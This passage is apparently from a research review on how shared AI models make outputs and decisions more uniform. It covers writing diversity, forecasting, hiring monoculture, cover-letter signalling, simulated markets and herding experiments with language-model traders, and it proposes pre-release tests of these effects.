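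The researchers compared the average human ratings with three kinds of score: those from six reward models, those from four language models used as automatic judges, and the probabilities that 56 language models assigned to each answer. All three agreed less with people when the answers were of similar quality or when the raters disagreed with one another. This is weaker evidence of a flaw than it first appears, because part of the drop is arithmetic. If people rate a group of answers almost equally, there is little difference left for any score to predict.

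Small errors in scoring equally good answers can have a large effect in training. Suppose half of users prefer answer A and half prefer answer B, but a reward model gives A 7.0 points and B 6.8. Training that only maximised this score would make the language model give A every time. An automatic judge with the same slight bias would then rate the result favourably. Jiang and colleagues did not test whether this causes the repetition they measured, and they list shared training data as another possible cause.

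### Whether people become more alike

Similar answers make what people produce less varied only if people use them. In the best-known experiment on this, reported in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story. One group worked alone, one could get a single story idea from GPT-4, and one could get up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing who had used AI.

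Stories by writers who could get one idea from AI scored 5.4% higher for novelty and 3.7% higher for usefulness (roughly, how publishable they were) than stories by people who wrote alone. With five ideas available, the gains were 8.1% and 9.0%. The least creative writers gained the most, and the most creative gained almost nothing. But stories by writers with access to AI were more similar to the others in their group, by 0.9 points on a 100-point scale with one idea and 0.7 points with five. These increases are small, but they equal 10.7% and 8.9% of the whole range of similarity scores among people who wrote alone. Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma because each writer benefits from using AI but readers get a narrower range of stories.

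GPT-4 is now an old model, and writers in the experiment couldn't converse with it. A replication described in *Epitome* (2025) also found less variety when writers got five suggestions, but it included only 31 writers. Larger experiments have since let people use chatbots more freely, with mixed results.

In *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026) studied 247 people who wrote short essays and stories. The average similarity of ideas was 0.748 among people with one AI assistant, 0.735 among people who worked alone, and 0.737 among people with two assistants, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. The two assistants had different roles, such as checking the logic and raising counterarguments, so the roles may have mattered more than the choice of companies. The difference between one assistant and two fell just short of statistical significance.

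Incentives also affect how varied AI-assisted writing is. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (Jo and Raghavan, 2026) reports an experiment in which 200 people wrote short stories and 400 wrote advertisements for a camera. Some could earn a bonus for originality and others for quality. The chatbot's complete drafts were strikingly alike, but people's edits restored much of the variety. Among people with AI, those offered the originality bonus produced more varied advertisements and copied less of the chatbot's text. The stories showed the same tendency, but the difference was not statistically significant. Even with the originality bonus, people with AI wrote less varied texts than people without it. More experienced AI users relied more on the chatbot's suggestions and wrote more similar texts, so practice does not seem to solve the problem.

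One experiment found no loss of variety. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 students up to 35 minutes to study a technical subject and write an essay about it. Essays by students who could use AI received higher grades and were no more alike than the others. About 70% of the students with access to AI used it, more often for explanations than for drafts. All the students received the same introductory text on their subject, which may have made even the essays written without AI similar.

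Together, the experiments suggest that AI makes writing more uniform when people take ideas or sentences from it, and that the effect is weaker when they use it to understand a subject or have a reason to stand out. The effect may be larger in ordinary use, where few people receive a bonus for originality. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) cites an analysis of 880,000 texts which found that language models made writing more uniform and less complex but did not change its core content.

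Most of this evidence concerns texts that people wrote with AI at hand. It doesn't show that their own thinking became more alike.

### Whether forecasters adopted the models' errors

Spiro's study of Metaculus forecasts comes closer to measuring what people think. The three models' errors had a correlation of 0.77, so averaging their forecasts is equivalent to averaging only about 1.2 independent forecasters. After ChatGPT launched, the community's forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but they were also moving towards the truth. Once Spiro allowed for this drift towards the truth, the models had no detectable influence on the community's forecasts.

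The study puts an upper bound on how large such an influence could plausibly have been. Apart from the drift, the community moved an estimated 2.3% of the distance between its earlier forecast and the models' answer (95% confidence interval: −2.7% to 7.3%). This makes wholesale copying very unlikely, at least among skilled forecasters in the first months after the launch. It does not rule out copying by a minority, because Metaculus reports a median, which a few members can hardly move.

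Spiro also compared how far people and models overestimated the chance of events in five subject areas, such as technology and health. The two patterns had a correlation of 0.87 before ChatGPT and −0.28 afterwards, although with only five areas the change could easily be due to chance. The earlier resemblance cannot have come from people using ChatGPT, and Spiro suggests that the models learned these biases from human writing. If so, shared mistakes do not show that the models influenced people. A study of homogenization needs measurements from before people adopted the model, or a comparison group without it.

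### What a test before release would need

A developer can measure how varied a model's answers are before release, because this requires only the model and a set of questions. Collecting 50 answers to each of 100 questions produces 5,000 answers, a small number for a developer. Turning the measurement into a test that could stop a release takes more work.

The test questions should come from real use, in the same proportions as people ask them. Infinity-Chat is a good start, but it contains only short English messages from people who used a free service in 2023 and 2024. Its questions are also public, so a developer could train a model to vary its answers to those questions and few others. Recent conversations from the developer's own users would be a better source. The test should also include several wordings of each question, because wording affects how much the answers vary.

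The test also needs answers from many different people, and these have become difficult to collect. Kumar and colleagues had to exclude about 41% of their recruits, and they suspect that many of these were automated programs. Supervised sessions like those of Contractor and Reyes are more reliable but more expensive. Texts from before November 2022 avoid the problem but don't cover recent subjects. The developer should compare one answer from each of many people with one model answer for each of many users. It should also include the previous model, since many users would otherwise ask that one.

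A threshold should refer to ideas and not only to embeddings. One possible measure is the chance that two randomly chosen users receive the same idea. Suppose people without the model choose evenly among ten ideas, so that two of them match with probability H = 10%. Two users of the model, which picks from the same ten ideas, match with probability M = 60%. If a share a of the population uses the model and adopts its idea, two randomly chosen people match with probability

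H + a²(M − H).

This is 10.5% when a tenth of the population uses the model, 22.5% when half does and 60% when everyone does. A limit on M that is reasonable for a model few people use may therefore be too loose for a popular one. The effect is smaller when people edit the model's answers, so the developer would also need an experiment to find out how many adopt the idea unchanged.

Testers must also decide when two answers contain the same idea. Schaeffer and colleagues propose collecting people's judgements of similarity and checking which automatic measure matches them best. No measure has yet passed such a check on the kind of questions people now ask chatbots. Testers need to measure quality as well as variety, because some small models in the multilingual study appeared highly varied in Japanese and Basque when they were writing nonsense.

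Finally, the test needs a rule for questions where agreement is desirable. If a thousand people ask for the maximum safe dose of a painkiller, varied answers are dangerous. Raters could first judge how many different answers to a question would be reasonable, as they did for Infinity-Chat. The developer could then require consistency on questions with only one reasonable answer and variety on those with many. The Infinity-Chat raters often disagreed about the same question, so the developer would have to leave such questions out or set a looser limit for them. The rule also needs an exception for advice that loses its value when everybody follows it, such as directions that send every driver down the same road.

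## Hiring when employers and applicants use the same models

Agreement between employers has a drawback even when the model they share is good, because ten employers who agree on the best applicant cannot all hire her. If they wrongly agree that someone is unsuitable, all ten will reject that person. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 60% of the Fortune 100, a list of the largest US companies, used algorithms from a single vendor, HireVue, in May 2023. Meanwhile, applicants use language models to write their cover letters.

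### How a better ranking can lead to worse hires

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) analyses two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. Every candidate has a true value, which is the same for both firms but unknown to them. Each firm can have its own evaluator rank the candidates, or it can use a vendor's algorithm. The evaluators are equally accurate and make independent errors. The vendor's ranking is more accurate, but if both firms use it, they get the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate on its list who is still available.

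Suppose three candidates are worth 20, 10 and 0 to a firm, in thousands of dollars of profit. In the Mallows model, a standard model of ranking errors, a ranking's probability is divided by a fixed factor for each pair of candidates in the wrong order. If this factor is 2 for the evaluators and 2.15 for the vendor, an evaluator puts the best candidate first 57.1% of the time and the vendor 59.5%. The table shows a firm's expected profit if it is equally likely to hire first or second.

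| | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 12.41 | 12.30 |
| Firm uses the vendor | 12.72 | 12.33 |

A firm earns more with the vendor's ranking whatever its rival does, so both firms use it and earn 12.33 each. They would have earned 12.41 each if neither had used it. Because both rely on the same ranking, they both miss the best candidate when it puts her last, which happens 12.9% of the time. If each firm used its own evaluator, both would miss her only 11.6% of the time, even though each evaluator is less accurate than the vendor. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare the result to Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes everyone's journey longer.

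They prove that this can happen at any level of human accuracy if independence and weak competition are both valuable. Independence is valuable if a firm's first choice is still better on average than its second choice when an equally accurate ranking puts someone else first. The firm that hires second then does better with its own ranking than with a copy of its rival's, because a copy always leaves it with its second choice, while its own ranking gives it its first choice whenever the two rankings disagree at the top. Weak competition is valuable if the firm that hires second does better when its rival used a less accurate ranking, because such a rival leaves better candidates behind.

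The proof starts with a vendor only as accurate as the firms' own evaluators and gradually raises its accuracy. At first, a firm whose rival uses the vendor does better with its own evaluator. Once the vendor is nearly perfect, the firm does better with the vendor too. At some accuracy in between, it earns the same either way. If both firms use the vendor at that accuracy, each earns what it would earn by switching to its own evaluator while its rival kept the vendor. After switching, it would earn more if its rival switched too, because a rival with its own evaluator is a weaker competitor. So both firms would do better if neither used the vendor. If the vendor becomes slightly more accurate still, both firms have a definite reason to use it, but both remain worse off than if neither did.

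The range in which this happens can be narrow. In the example, the vendor must put the best candidate first between 59.3% and 60.5% of the time. Below that range at least one firm keeps its own evaluator, and above it both firms gain from the vendor. The losses can be small too. Joint adoption reduces profits by 0.7% in the example and by about 4% in one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's. In their example with three firms, the average value of a hire falls only from 0.552 to 0.551. Firms lose nothing by sharing a ranking under some other models of ranking errors, such as the Plackett–Luce model, which fills a ranking from the top by drawing at random from the remaining candidates, with better candidates more likely to be drawn. Under another model, with 15 candidates, a firm can even do better with a copy of its rival's list than with an equally accurate list of its own.

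In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) prove that once no firm can gain by switching to another ranking, the hires are together worth at least half of what the best possible choice of rankings would produce. This holds for any number of firms and rankings. The proof looks at the candidates who would be hired under the best choice. If candidates worth at least half of that best total have already gone to other firms, the actual hires include them and are worth at least that much. Otherwise, candidates worth more than half of the best total were still available, and the firms could have got at least that value by switching. Since no firm can gain by switching, their actual hires must already be worth at least as much.

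The result assumes that no candidate has a negative value and, roughly, that each ranking is more likely to order two candidates correctly than incorrectly. Kleinberg and colleagues find the guarantee reassuring, but it still allows a loss of nearly half, which would be a disaster for any employer. The small losses in the examples are more reassuring.

### What happens to the applicant

These models measure the loss to employers. Suppose a good applicant applies to ten employers, each of which wrongly rejects good applicants 20% of the time, independently of the others. The probability that all ten reject her is 0.2¹⁰, about one in ten million. If all ten instead adopt the same AI model, which wrongly rejects good applicants only 10% of the time, they make half as many mistakes, but they all make the same ones, so one good applicant in ten is rejected by all ten employers.

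| Employers using the shared model | Average rate of wrong rejection | Good applicants rejected by all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 1 in 10 million |
| 5 | 15% | 1 in 31,250 |
| 8 | 12% | 1 in 250 |
| 9 | 11% | 1 in 50 |
| 10 | 10% | 1 in 10 |

A benchmark would show only that the model is twice as accurate as the employers. Most of the increase in applicants rejected by every employer comes when the last few employers adopt the model, because even one or two employers deciding independently give a wrongly rejected applicant a good chance of being hired.

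Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, propose a measure of how far failures fall on the same people, which they call outcome homogenization. If k employers have failure rates f₁, f₂, …, fₖ, it is

H = (share of people whom all k employers fail) / (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₖ).

The denominator is the share of people who would fail at every employer if failures were independent. H is 1 in that case and greater than 1 when failures are concentrated on the same people. When all ten employers in the example use the shared model, H is 0.1/0.1¹⁰, or one billion.

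H can be high even when few people fail everywhere. If two employers use the same model and it fails a share f of applicants, H = f/f² = 1/f, so H is 2 when the model fails half of all applicants and 100 when it fails 1%. Bommasani and Creel's team divided by the expected rate so that a high average accuracy would not hide the few people who fail everywhere. A tester should still report the share of people who fail everywhere alongside H.

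The team also tested whether sharing training data or a pretrained model makes models fail the same people. On German credit records and US census data, models trained on the same sample generally had a higher H than models trained on separate samples, although their error rates were nearly identical. Results were mixed for models built on the same pretrained model. In the census data, H was close to 1 for racial groups but higher for individuals, so an audit that only compares groups could miss people whom every model fails.

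### How often language models reject the same people

Besides the 71 language models described earlier, Kim and colleagues compared 349 models, most of them open, on 12,032 harder questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had picked wrong answers at random.

The same study had 20 models rate how well 60 CVs matched 30 job descriptions. Judged against human ratings, two typical models from different companies had errors that correlated at about 0.65. Some of this correlation may come from mistakes by the human raters, since a wrong human rating makes every model appear to err in the same direction.

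Kim's team then simulated employers that each interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers chose at random, only 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those people were probably such a poor match for the job that any competent recruiter would have turned them down.

In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) examined how training affects this agreement. They tested ten open models, each before and after the further training that makes a model helpful. Each model repeatedly chose between two invented applicants for jobs in 76 occupations. The researchers varied one applicant's name and graduation year to signal race, sex and age. They counted that applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models usually chose the other one.

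The base versions excluded 5.6% of applicants and the finished versions 17.3%. If each model had been equally likely to favour either applicant, independently of the others, the figure would have been about 1%. Most of the rise occurred because the finished models gave more weight to qualifications, as an employer would want, and so more often favoured the same applicant. But further training also made eight of the ten models less favourable to older applicants. The finished versions excluded 20.1% of applicants aged 45 to 58 and 14.5% of those aged 22 to 35. All ten models were small enough to run on a single graphics chip, so the largest commercial models may behave differently.

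Real hiring decisions are much harder to obtain. Bommasani and Bana's team got them from pymetrics, a vendor whose algorithms (not language models) judged applicants by how they played a set of online games. Between December 2018 and December 2022, about 3.4 million people applied for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The algorithms rejected 10% of the people who applied for four positions every time, and 4% of those who applied for ten. If rejections had been independent at the average rate of about 42%, these figures would have been about 3% and 0.02%.

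The team also had pymetrics run a random sample of applicants through 495 of its models. Every applicant in the final sample of 939 passed at least 52 of them. But people apply only for some jobs. When the researchers limited each person to models for related jobs, an applicant needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models' decisions were independent.

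For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which economists sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US firms. The share of applicants rejected by every firm was about what would be expected if the firms decided independently. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that centralised screening may explain the difference from the pymetrics results. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the economists made their invented applicants about equally appealing, which gave the firms little reason to reject the same ones, whereas real applicants differ in ability. The pymetrics study has no separate measure of ability, so it cannot show how many of the repeated rejections were mistakes. Some of the repetition also came from shared data. Pymetrics reused a person's game results for 330 days, so one poor performance could count against them at every employer.

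The pymetrics data also show how an average can hide unequal treatment. US regulators look more closely at a hiring method if one group's selection rate is less than four fifths of the highest group's rate and the gap is statistically significant. Every racial group passed this test when all positions were combined. When the researchers tested each position separately, 10.6% of positions failed it for Black applicants.

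### Whether a shared model puts more people out of work

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), Hedden and Raghavan doubt that monoculture raises the risk of exclusion. (Raghavan is also an author of the 2021 model.) If 100 people apply for ten jobs, 90 will not get one, whether the employers share one ranking or use ten. With a shared ranking, the first employer hires the top applicant, the next hires the runner-up, and so on. An applicant rejected by one employer can still be hired by a later one, because each hire removes someone ranked higher.

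The example of the ten employers gives a different result because each employer accepts everyone who meets a fixed standard. More people then get at least one acceptance when the ten employers judge independently than when they share one judgement, which amounts to assuming that there are more jobs. If the number of jobs is fixed, a good applicant whom the model misjudges may still not be hired, but somebody else gets the job and the number of people without work stays the same. The increase from one in ten million to one in ten is therefore not a forecast of unemployment.

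Hedden and Raghavan apply similar reasoning to groups. A shared algorithm is not necessarily more likely than separate ones to shut out a whole group. The argument that it is assumes that ten separate algorithms would all have to be biased to have the same effect as one biased shared algorithm, but people can also miss out when no algorithm ranks them low. If every employer ranks someone second and each has a different first choice, that person gets no job. With three candidates, two jobs and random rankings, a given candidate misses out a third of the time either way, under 2 of the 6 possible shared rankings or 12 of the 36 possible pairs of separate ones.

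Sharing one algorithm can be better or worse for groups than using separate ones, depending on which algorithms are available. If every available algorithm puts some group at the bottom, a shared algorithm is certain to shut a group out, while separate ones may not. If no available algorithm does this, a shared one cannot shut out a whole group, but separate ones still might by chance. Bias may also be easier to find and correct in one algorithm than in the combined results of many.

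Simulations by Kim's team support part of this argument. With 60 applicants and 30 jobs, those who found work got employers they liked better when all employers used the same model, because the favoured applicants had several offers to choose from. But sending more applications helped less. Applicants who sent 30 were only about twice as likely to find a job as those who sent one, compared with about seven times as likely when employers chose at random.

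Hedden and Raghavan are right when the number of jobs is fixed, but some decisions have no such limit. A bank can lend to everyone who meets its standard, so if all banks use the same model, a person it wrongly rejects gets no loan and nobody else gets one instead. The original arithmetic applies in full to such cases. Employers also sometimes leave a post empty when they find nobody suitable, and Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that more searches could fail if all firms pursue the same candidates.

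Their count also covers only one round of hiring. If a fixed model wrongly ranks someone last this month, it will do so again next month, while separate judgements would spread the same number of rejections over more people. Long unemployment does more damage than a short spell, so rejecting the same people repeatedly does more harm even if the total number of rejections stays the same. Hedden and Raghavan point out that a shared algorithm need not be fixed, because firms experiment with their algorithms and can make them partly random, but this weakens the objection only where firms do so.

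They find a different objection more convincing. Several algorithms together contain more information about candidates than a single one of the same accuracy, and a single algorithm tends to favour familiar types of candidate over those it has little data on. A vendor could recover much of this information by combining many algorithms into one, but it is unclear whether rival firms could do this in practice.

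### Independent compared with what

The example also assumes that employers without the shared model make independent mistakes. Suppose instead that a quarter of good applicants have unusual careers, and that each employer rejects these applicants 80% of the time and never rejects other good applicants. The average rate of wrong rejection is still 20%, but even without shared software, 2.7% of good applicants (0.25 × 0.8¹⁰) are rejected by all ten employers. The shared model then raises this share to 10%, roughly a fourfold increase instead of a millionfold one.

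By the formula above, H for these ten separate employers is about 262,000, which looks like an extreme monoculture. If the baseline takes into account that some careers are harder to judge, H is 1, because the employers' decisions are independent for any given type of applicant. Both figures are calculated correctly, but from different baselines.

Jo shows how much this choice matters for language models. When Jo adjusted earlier studies' baseline for the difficulty of each question, much of the excess agreement on two large sets of test questions disappeared, and some pairs of models appeared to agree slightly less than expected.

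The result also depends on which models are tested, because a tester has to estimate each question's difficulty from those models' answers. When Jo analysed only OpenAI's models, they showed almost no excess agreement, since any mistake they shared made the question look hard. The excess agreement appeared as Jo added other companies' models, which got some of those questions right. The test is therefore least sensitive where monoculture is strongest. Jo also proves that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement.

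The baseline should be the decisions that the same employers make now about the same applicants, not whichever baseline looks best for the developer, because a decision about release depends on what would change if employers adopted the model. In the example, that baseline is 2.7%. The share of good applicants whom every employer rejects can also be measured without a baseline, and it is the figure that matters to the applicants.

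### When everyone can write a good letter

Applicants use language models too, which can make their letters less informative. Suppose that half of all applicants are able. Writing a letter tailored to the job costs an able applicant $5 worth of time and a less able one $20, and the better chance of getting the job is worth $10 to either. Only the able applicants write tailored letters, so an employer can recognise them. Economists call such a letter a costly signal. If a chatbot then writes tailored letters for free, everybody sends one, and a tailored letter tells the employer only that there is a 50% chance the applicant is able, even though a grader could give every letter full marks.

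Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied this on Freelancer.com, where workers bid for small jobs such as building a website. For each coding job, workers submit a price and a short written proposal. They used a language model to rate how closely each proposal fitted the job, and click data to measure how long the worker had spent on it. Before language models came into wide use, tailoring a proposal one standard deviation more closely to the job improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26, where prices ranged from $30 to $250. Workers who put more effort into a proposal tended to tailor it more closely and were more likely to complete the job.

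Afterwards, employers were willing to pay far less for tailoring, and it no longer predicted whether a worker would finish the job. Among proposals written with the website's own AI tool, the more tailored ones had taken less effort.

Language models may also have changed how productive workers were and which jobs employers posted. To isolate the effect of the letters, Galdin and Silbert built a mathematical model of the market in which able workers find it easier to write a good proposal. They estimated each worker's ability and costs from the price and effort the worker chose, using data from before language models. They then simulated the same market without informative letters.

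| Outcome | Change without informative letters |
|---|---|
| Hiring of the most able fifth of workers | −19% |
| Hiring of the least able fifth | +14% |
| Average wages | −5% |
| Jobs that lead to a hire | −1.5% |
| Workers' total gain from the market | −4% |
| Employers' total gain from the market | up by less than 1% |

Without letters, employers have little evidence of ability, because a worker's visible record, such as ratings on the website, explained only about 3% of the differences in ability. Workers therefore compete on price, which puts more able workers at a disadvantage because they tend to charge more. Employers end up about as well off as before, because they hire less able people but pay them less. The figures are a model's predictions for an extreme case in which letters carry no information, not observed changes.

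*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied the same website after it introduced its AI writing tool on 19 April 2023. Only workers with certain paid memberships could use the tool, which allowed a comparison with other workers. Among more than five million applications, the correlation between a tailored letter and a reply from the employer fell by 52%. It also fell for letters written without the tool, so workers who still wrote their own letters benefited less from doing so. Employers relied more on workers' reputation scores, whose correlation with replies rose by 22%. This may make it harder for newcomers to find work.

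Workers with access to the tool were about 5% more likely to get a reply, although this estimate is fragile. Cui and colleagues found no change in wages or in the total number of interviews and hires. If both results are right, workers with the tool gained at the expense of the others, as the applicants for flats did in the earlier example. The finding on total hires is consistent with Galdin and Silbert, who predict only a small fall in hiring and a larger change in who gets the jobs. Cui and colleagues did not estimate workers' ability, so they could not check the prediction about who gets the jobs.

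### What a developer could measure

Before release, a developer can check whether a model recognises the better applicant. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, 2026) found that many models do not do so consistently. The models also often picked a winner between equally qualified applicants when they should have declined to choose. Such a pick does little harm at one employer, since someone has to get the job, but if the model picks the same person at every employer, the other is rejected every time despite being equally qualified.

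To measure joint failure, the developer can give the same applications to its new model, its previous model and its competitors' models, and keep every decision instead of only the averages. It should report how many good applicants every model rejects, for individuals as well as for groups, and have several recruiters judge the same applications for comparison. Bone and colleagues think regulators should run standard audits of this kind, because no single employer can see how closely its biases match those of other employers.

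A vendor can also train its models so that they fail on different people. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, study how to produce several accurate models from one set of data while making it unlikely that all of them misjudge the same person. Repeating the training with different random choices helps if the error arose by chance during training, but not if the data contain nobody like the applicant. If a group of well-qualified people makes up 1 in 1,000 applicants, a sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of including none of them, and every model trained on it may then reject the whole group. The chance of including none of them falls to 0.7% with a sample of 5,000.

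Employers could add randomness themselves, which Hedden and Raghavan say the philosopher Kathleen Creel favours. If each of the ten employers sent a random tenth of the applications the model rejected to a recruiter who recognised good applicants, the share of good applicants rejected everywhere would fall from 10% to 0.1 × 0.9¹⁰, or 3.5%. But recruiters would also have to read a tenth of the unsuitable applications.

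The developer of a writing tool could recruit people whose ability it has already measured and ask employers to judge their cover letters. All the applicants in a trial pool should have the tool, because a few AI-written letters among many ordinary ones would not change how employers read letters. If employers can no longer pick out the able applicants, the tool has removed information that employers used to get from letters, even if the letters are good. A trial could not show what employers will rely on instead after a few months, or whether the change will hurt newcomers.

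The developer also doesn't control how many employers adopt its model, whether they let it reject people without human review, or how many other vendors build products on it. It can calculate total exclusion for each level of adoption, as in the table of ten employers. But it then has to know the actual level quite precisely, because the last two employers to adopt the model raise total exclusion 25-fold.

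## Rehearsing a release in simulated markets

When employers can no longer learn anything from cover letters, they look for other signs of ability, and applicants adapt in turn. A trial that records only people's first reactions to a model misses these later adjustments. Joel Leibo, a researcher at Google DeepMind, suggests using a simulated society to look for them before release. In a short talk, *AGI-Complete Evaluation* (Leibo, 2024), he discusses what he and others call destabilization risks. These arise when people change their behaviour in response to a technology and a custom or institution that relied on the old behaviour breaks down.

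One of his examples concerns restaurants in a part of London where tables are hard to get. An AI assistant could book several tables for the same evening and cancel all but one. This does little harm if one person does it, but if everyone does, restaurants will start charging for cancellations or stop taking bookings by phone.

In game theory, an equilibrium is a situation in which nobody gains by changing their behaviour alone. Suppose a spare booking is worth $2 to a diner but takes $5 worth of time on the phone. Nobody makes spare bookings, so restaurants can take bookings on trust. Once an assistant makes the calls for free, every diner gains by making spare bookings, and the old equilibrium disappears. Leibo asks which other customs survive only because some action, such as producing misinformation, is expensive. The move to a new equilibrium can take months or a few years, because each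 person who changes gives others more reason to change. The new equilibrium can be better than the old one, so a simulation should look for benefits too.

Leibo recommends agent-based modelling, in which a computer simulates many individuals and researchers observe what they produce together. Language models can play the individuals, and he expects the simulations to improve as the models do. This improvement is plausible when the individuals are AI agents that act on people's behalf, since the simulation can use the real agents. It is less certain when the models play people, because a more capable model does not necessarily behave more like a person.

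### How such a simulation runs

The researchers first give each agent a role, which specifies whom it represents, its goals and the information it starts with. An ordinary program enforces the rules of exchange, such as who gets the last item and how prices change. In every round, the program shows each agent the information it is allowed to see, collects the agents' decisions and updates the market. After many rounds, the researchers measure outcomes such as prices, unmet requests and the largest sellers' share of business.

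A developer could test a model before release by running the same simulated market with the current model and with the new one, then comparing the outcomes. It could also vary the share of agents that use the new model. The French job-counselling trial varied the share of people who got help in real labour markets, which took many months and affected thousands of people. A simulation is much faster and affects nobody, but its accuracy depends on how realistic its agents and rules are.

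### A herding experiment with AI traders

Herding means following what others do instead of one's own information. In a financial market, it can drive prices far from what assets are worth. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2026), two economists at the US Federal Reserve repeated a 2009 herding experiment by the economists Cipriani and Guarino, using language models in place of human traders. In the original experiment, 32 finance professionals in London traded an imaginary asset.

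The asset is worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability, and its price starts at 50. Traders act one after another, and each sees the earlier trades and receives a private signal, either white or blue. The signal is white 70% of the time if the asset is worth 100, and blue 70% of the time if it is worth 0. Before learning the colour, traders state whether they would buy, sell or not trade for each colour. Traders who would make the same trade whatever the colour are ignoring their signal. They are herding if that trade follows the majority of earlier trades, and contrarian if it goes against it.

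After each trade, a computer resets the price to the asset's expected value, given all the trades so far. If q is the probability that the asset is worth 100, the price is 100q. One purchase raises q from 0.5 to 0.7 and the price to 70. For the next trader, a white signal makes the asset worth

100 × 0.7q / (0.7q + 0.3(1 − q)) ≈ 84,

and a blue signal makes it worth

100 × 0.3q / (0.3q + 0.7(1 − q)) = 50.

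The trader should therefore buy on white and sell on blue, whatever trades came before. The price already reflects everything those trades reveal, so herding is never profitable.

In a second version, herding can be profitable. The price now reflects an 85% chance that nothing has happened to the asset, in which case it is worth 50 and the trades are random, so the price reacts slowly to purchases and sales. But traders who receive a signal know that something has happened. After two purchases, the price is only 58, while a trader with a blue signal should value the asset at about 69 and buy it despite the signal.

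Hansen and Lee gave these tasks to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 and Amazon's Nova Pro, and averaged the results.

| Share of decisions | People, herding never pays | AI, herding never pays | People, herding can pay | AI, herding can pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the signal for both colours | 46% | 61% | 51% | 97% |
| Followed it for one colour, no trade for the other | 20% | 29% | 20% | 3% |
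| Herded | 5% | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| Contrarian | 9% | 9% | 2% | 0% |

The models never herded, and the professionals seldom did, though the professionals' split between herding and contrarian trades is an estimate. A larger difference is that the models used their own signals more consistently than the professionals did.

They did so mostly by overlooking the other traders. Many valued the asset at 70 after a white signal and at 30 after a blue one, whatever had happened in the market. One agent was willing to buy at about 16 on a blue signal because 16 is less than 30, although the last four traders had all sold. In the second version, herding would have been profitable in 37% of the models' decisions, but they did not herd in any of them.

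A bank would want its models to herd when herding is profitable. When Hansen and Lee told the models when that was, the models herded in 47% of decisions in the second version of the experiment, and their average expected profit rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency. The low rate of herding therefore describes general-purpose models without financial tuning. In simulations of 100 trading rounds, these profit-seeking agents usually brought the price to its true value faster than the others. But in a few runs, early wrong signals led the agents to copy one another, and the price could end almost 100 points from the true value.

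The experiment also gave every trader an independent signal. In a real market, many agents will read the same company report. If they are copies of one model, they may all misread it in the same way and make the same bad trade. Because none of them would be following another, the experiment would record no herding.

### Acting alike without copying

Officials sometimes use "herding" for this second problem as well. In 2023 Gary Gensler, then chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, warned of herding by firms "getting the same signal from a base model or data aggregator". *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) quotes this warning and reports an experiment in which copying was impossible. The researchers asked 301 Americans and 16 language models 12 questions, each calling for an answer such as a city, a colour or a letter of the alphabet.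 Some participants only had to give a valid answer. Others were rewarded for giving the same answer as an unseen partner, or for giving a different one. Each model answered each question 50 times under each set of instructions.

| Goal | Agreement between two people | Two copies of one model | Two models chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any valid answer | 14% | 58% | 36% |
| The same answer | 31% | 72% | 52% |
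| A different answer | 4% | 27% | 8% |

The models did respond to the goal, but copies of one model still made the same choice far too often when they were supposed to differ. Their written reasoning was usually sound. They planned to choose something obscure, but too often they chose the same obscure thing.

Two players who each choose evenly at random among n answers differ with probability (n − 1)/n, or 96% for the 26 letters of the alphabet. Two copies that always answer identically never differ, so success requires either different players or randomness. When Ballestero and colleagues had the models list 100 answers and pick one at random, agreement between copies fell to 12%, which shows that the models were capable of more randomness than they had displayed. Raising the temperature also reduced agreement, though not enough to match people. Telling a model that its partner was an identical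 copy lowered agreement by only two percentage points.

Copies of Gemma 3 agreed 93% of the time when they should have differed, compared with 39% for copies of GPT-4o and 11% for copies of DeepSeek-R1. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the averages may not hold for current models, but the wide range is a good reason to test each new model.

These results are compatible with Hansen and Lee's. An agent herds if a change in the record of what others have done leads it to follow the majority while its own information stays the same. Agents that share a source can act alike even if the record has no effect on them, because they have the same information or interpret it in the same way. A tester can measure herding by showing an agent different records of earlier trades while keeping its own information the same, and can measure the effect of a shared source by hiding the records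 and counting how often agents still agree.

The two can also combine. *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses people who judge one after another whether a news story is true. Each person has a private impression, which is right with probability q, and sees the earlier judgments. Everyone also sees the same AI label, which is right with probability α. If the weight of evidence that is right with probability p is L(p) = log(p/(1 − p)), the label is worth

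k = L(α) / L(q)

private impressions. When k is at least 1, the first person does best to follow the label whatever her own impression. Her judgment then tells the next person nothing new, so he follows the label too, and so does everyone after him. A thousand people who agree provide no more evidence than the label alone.

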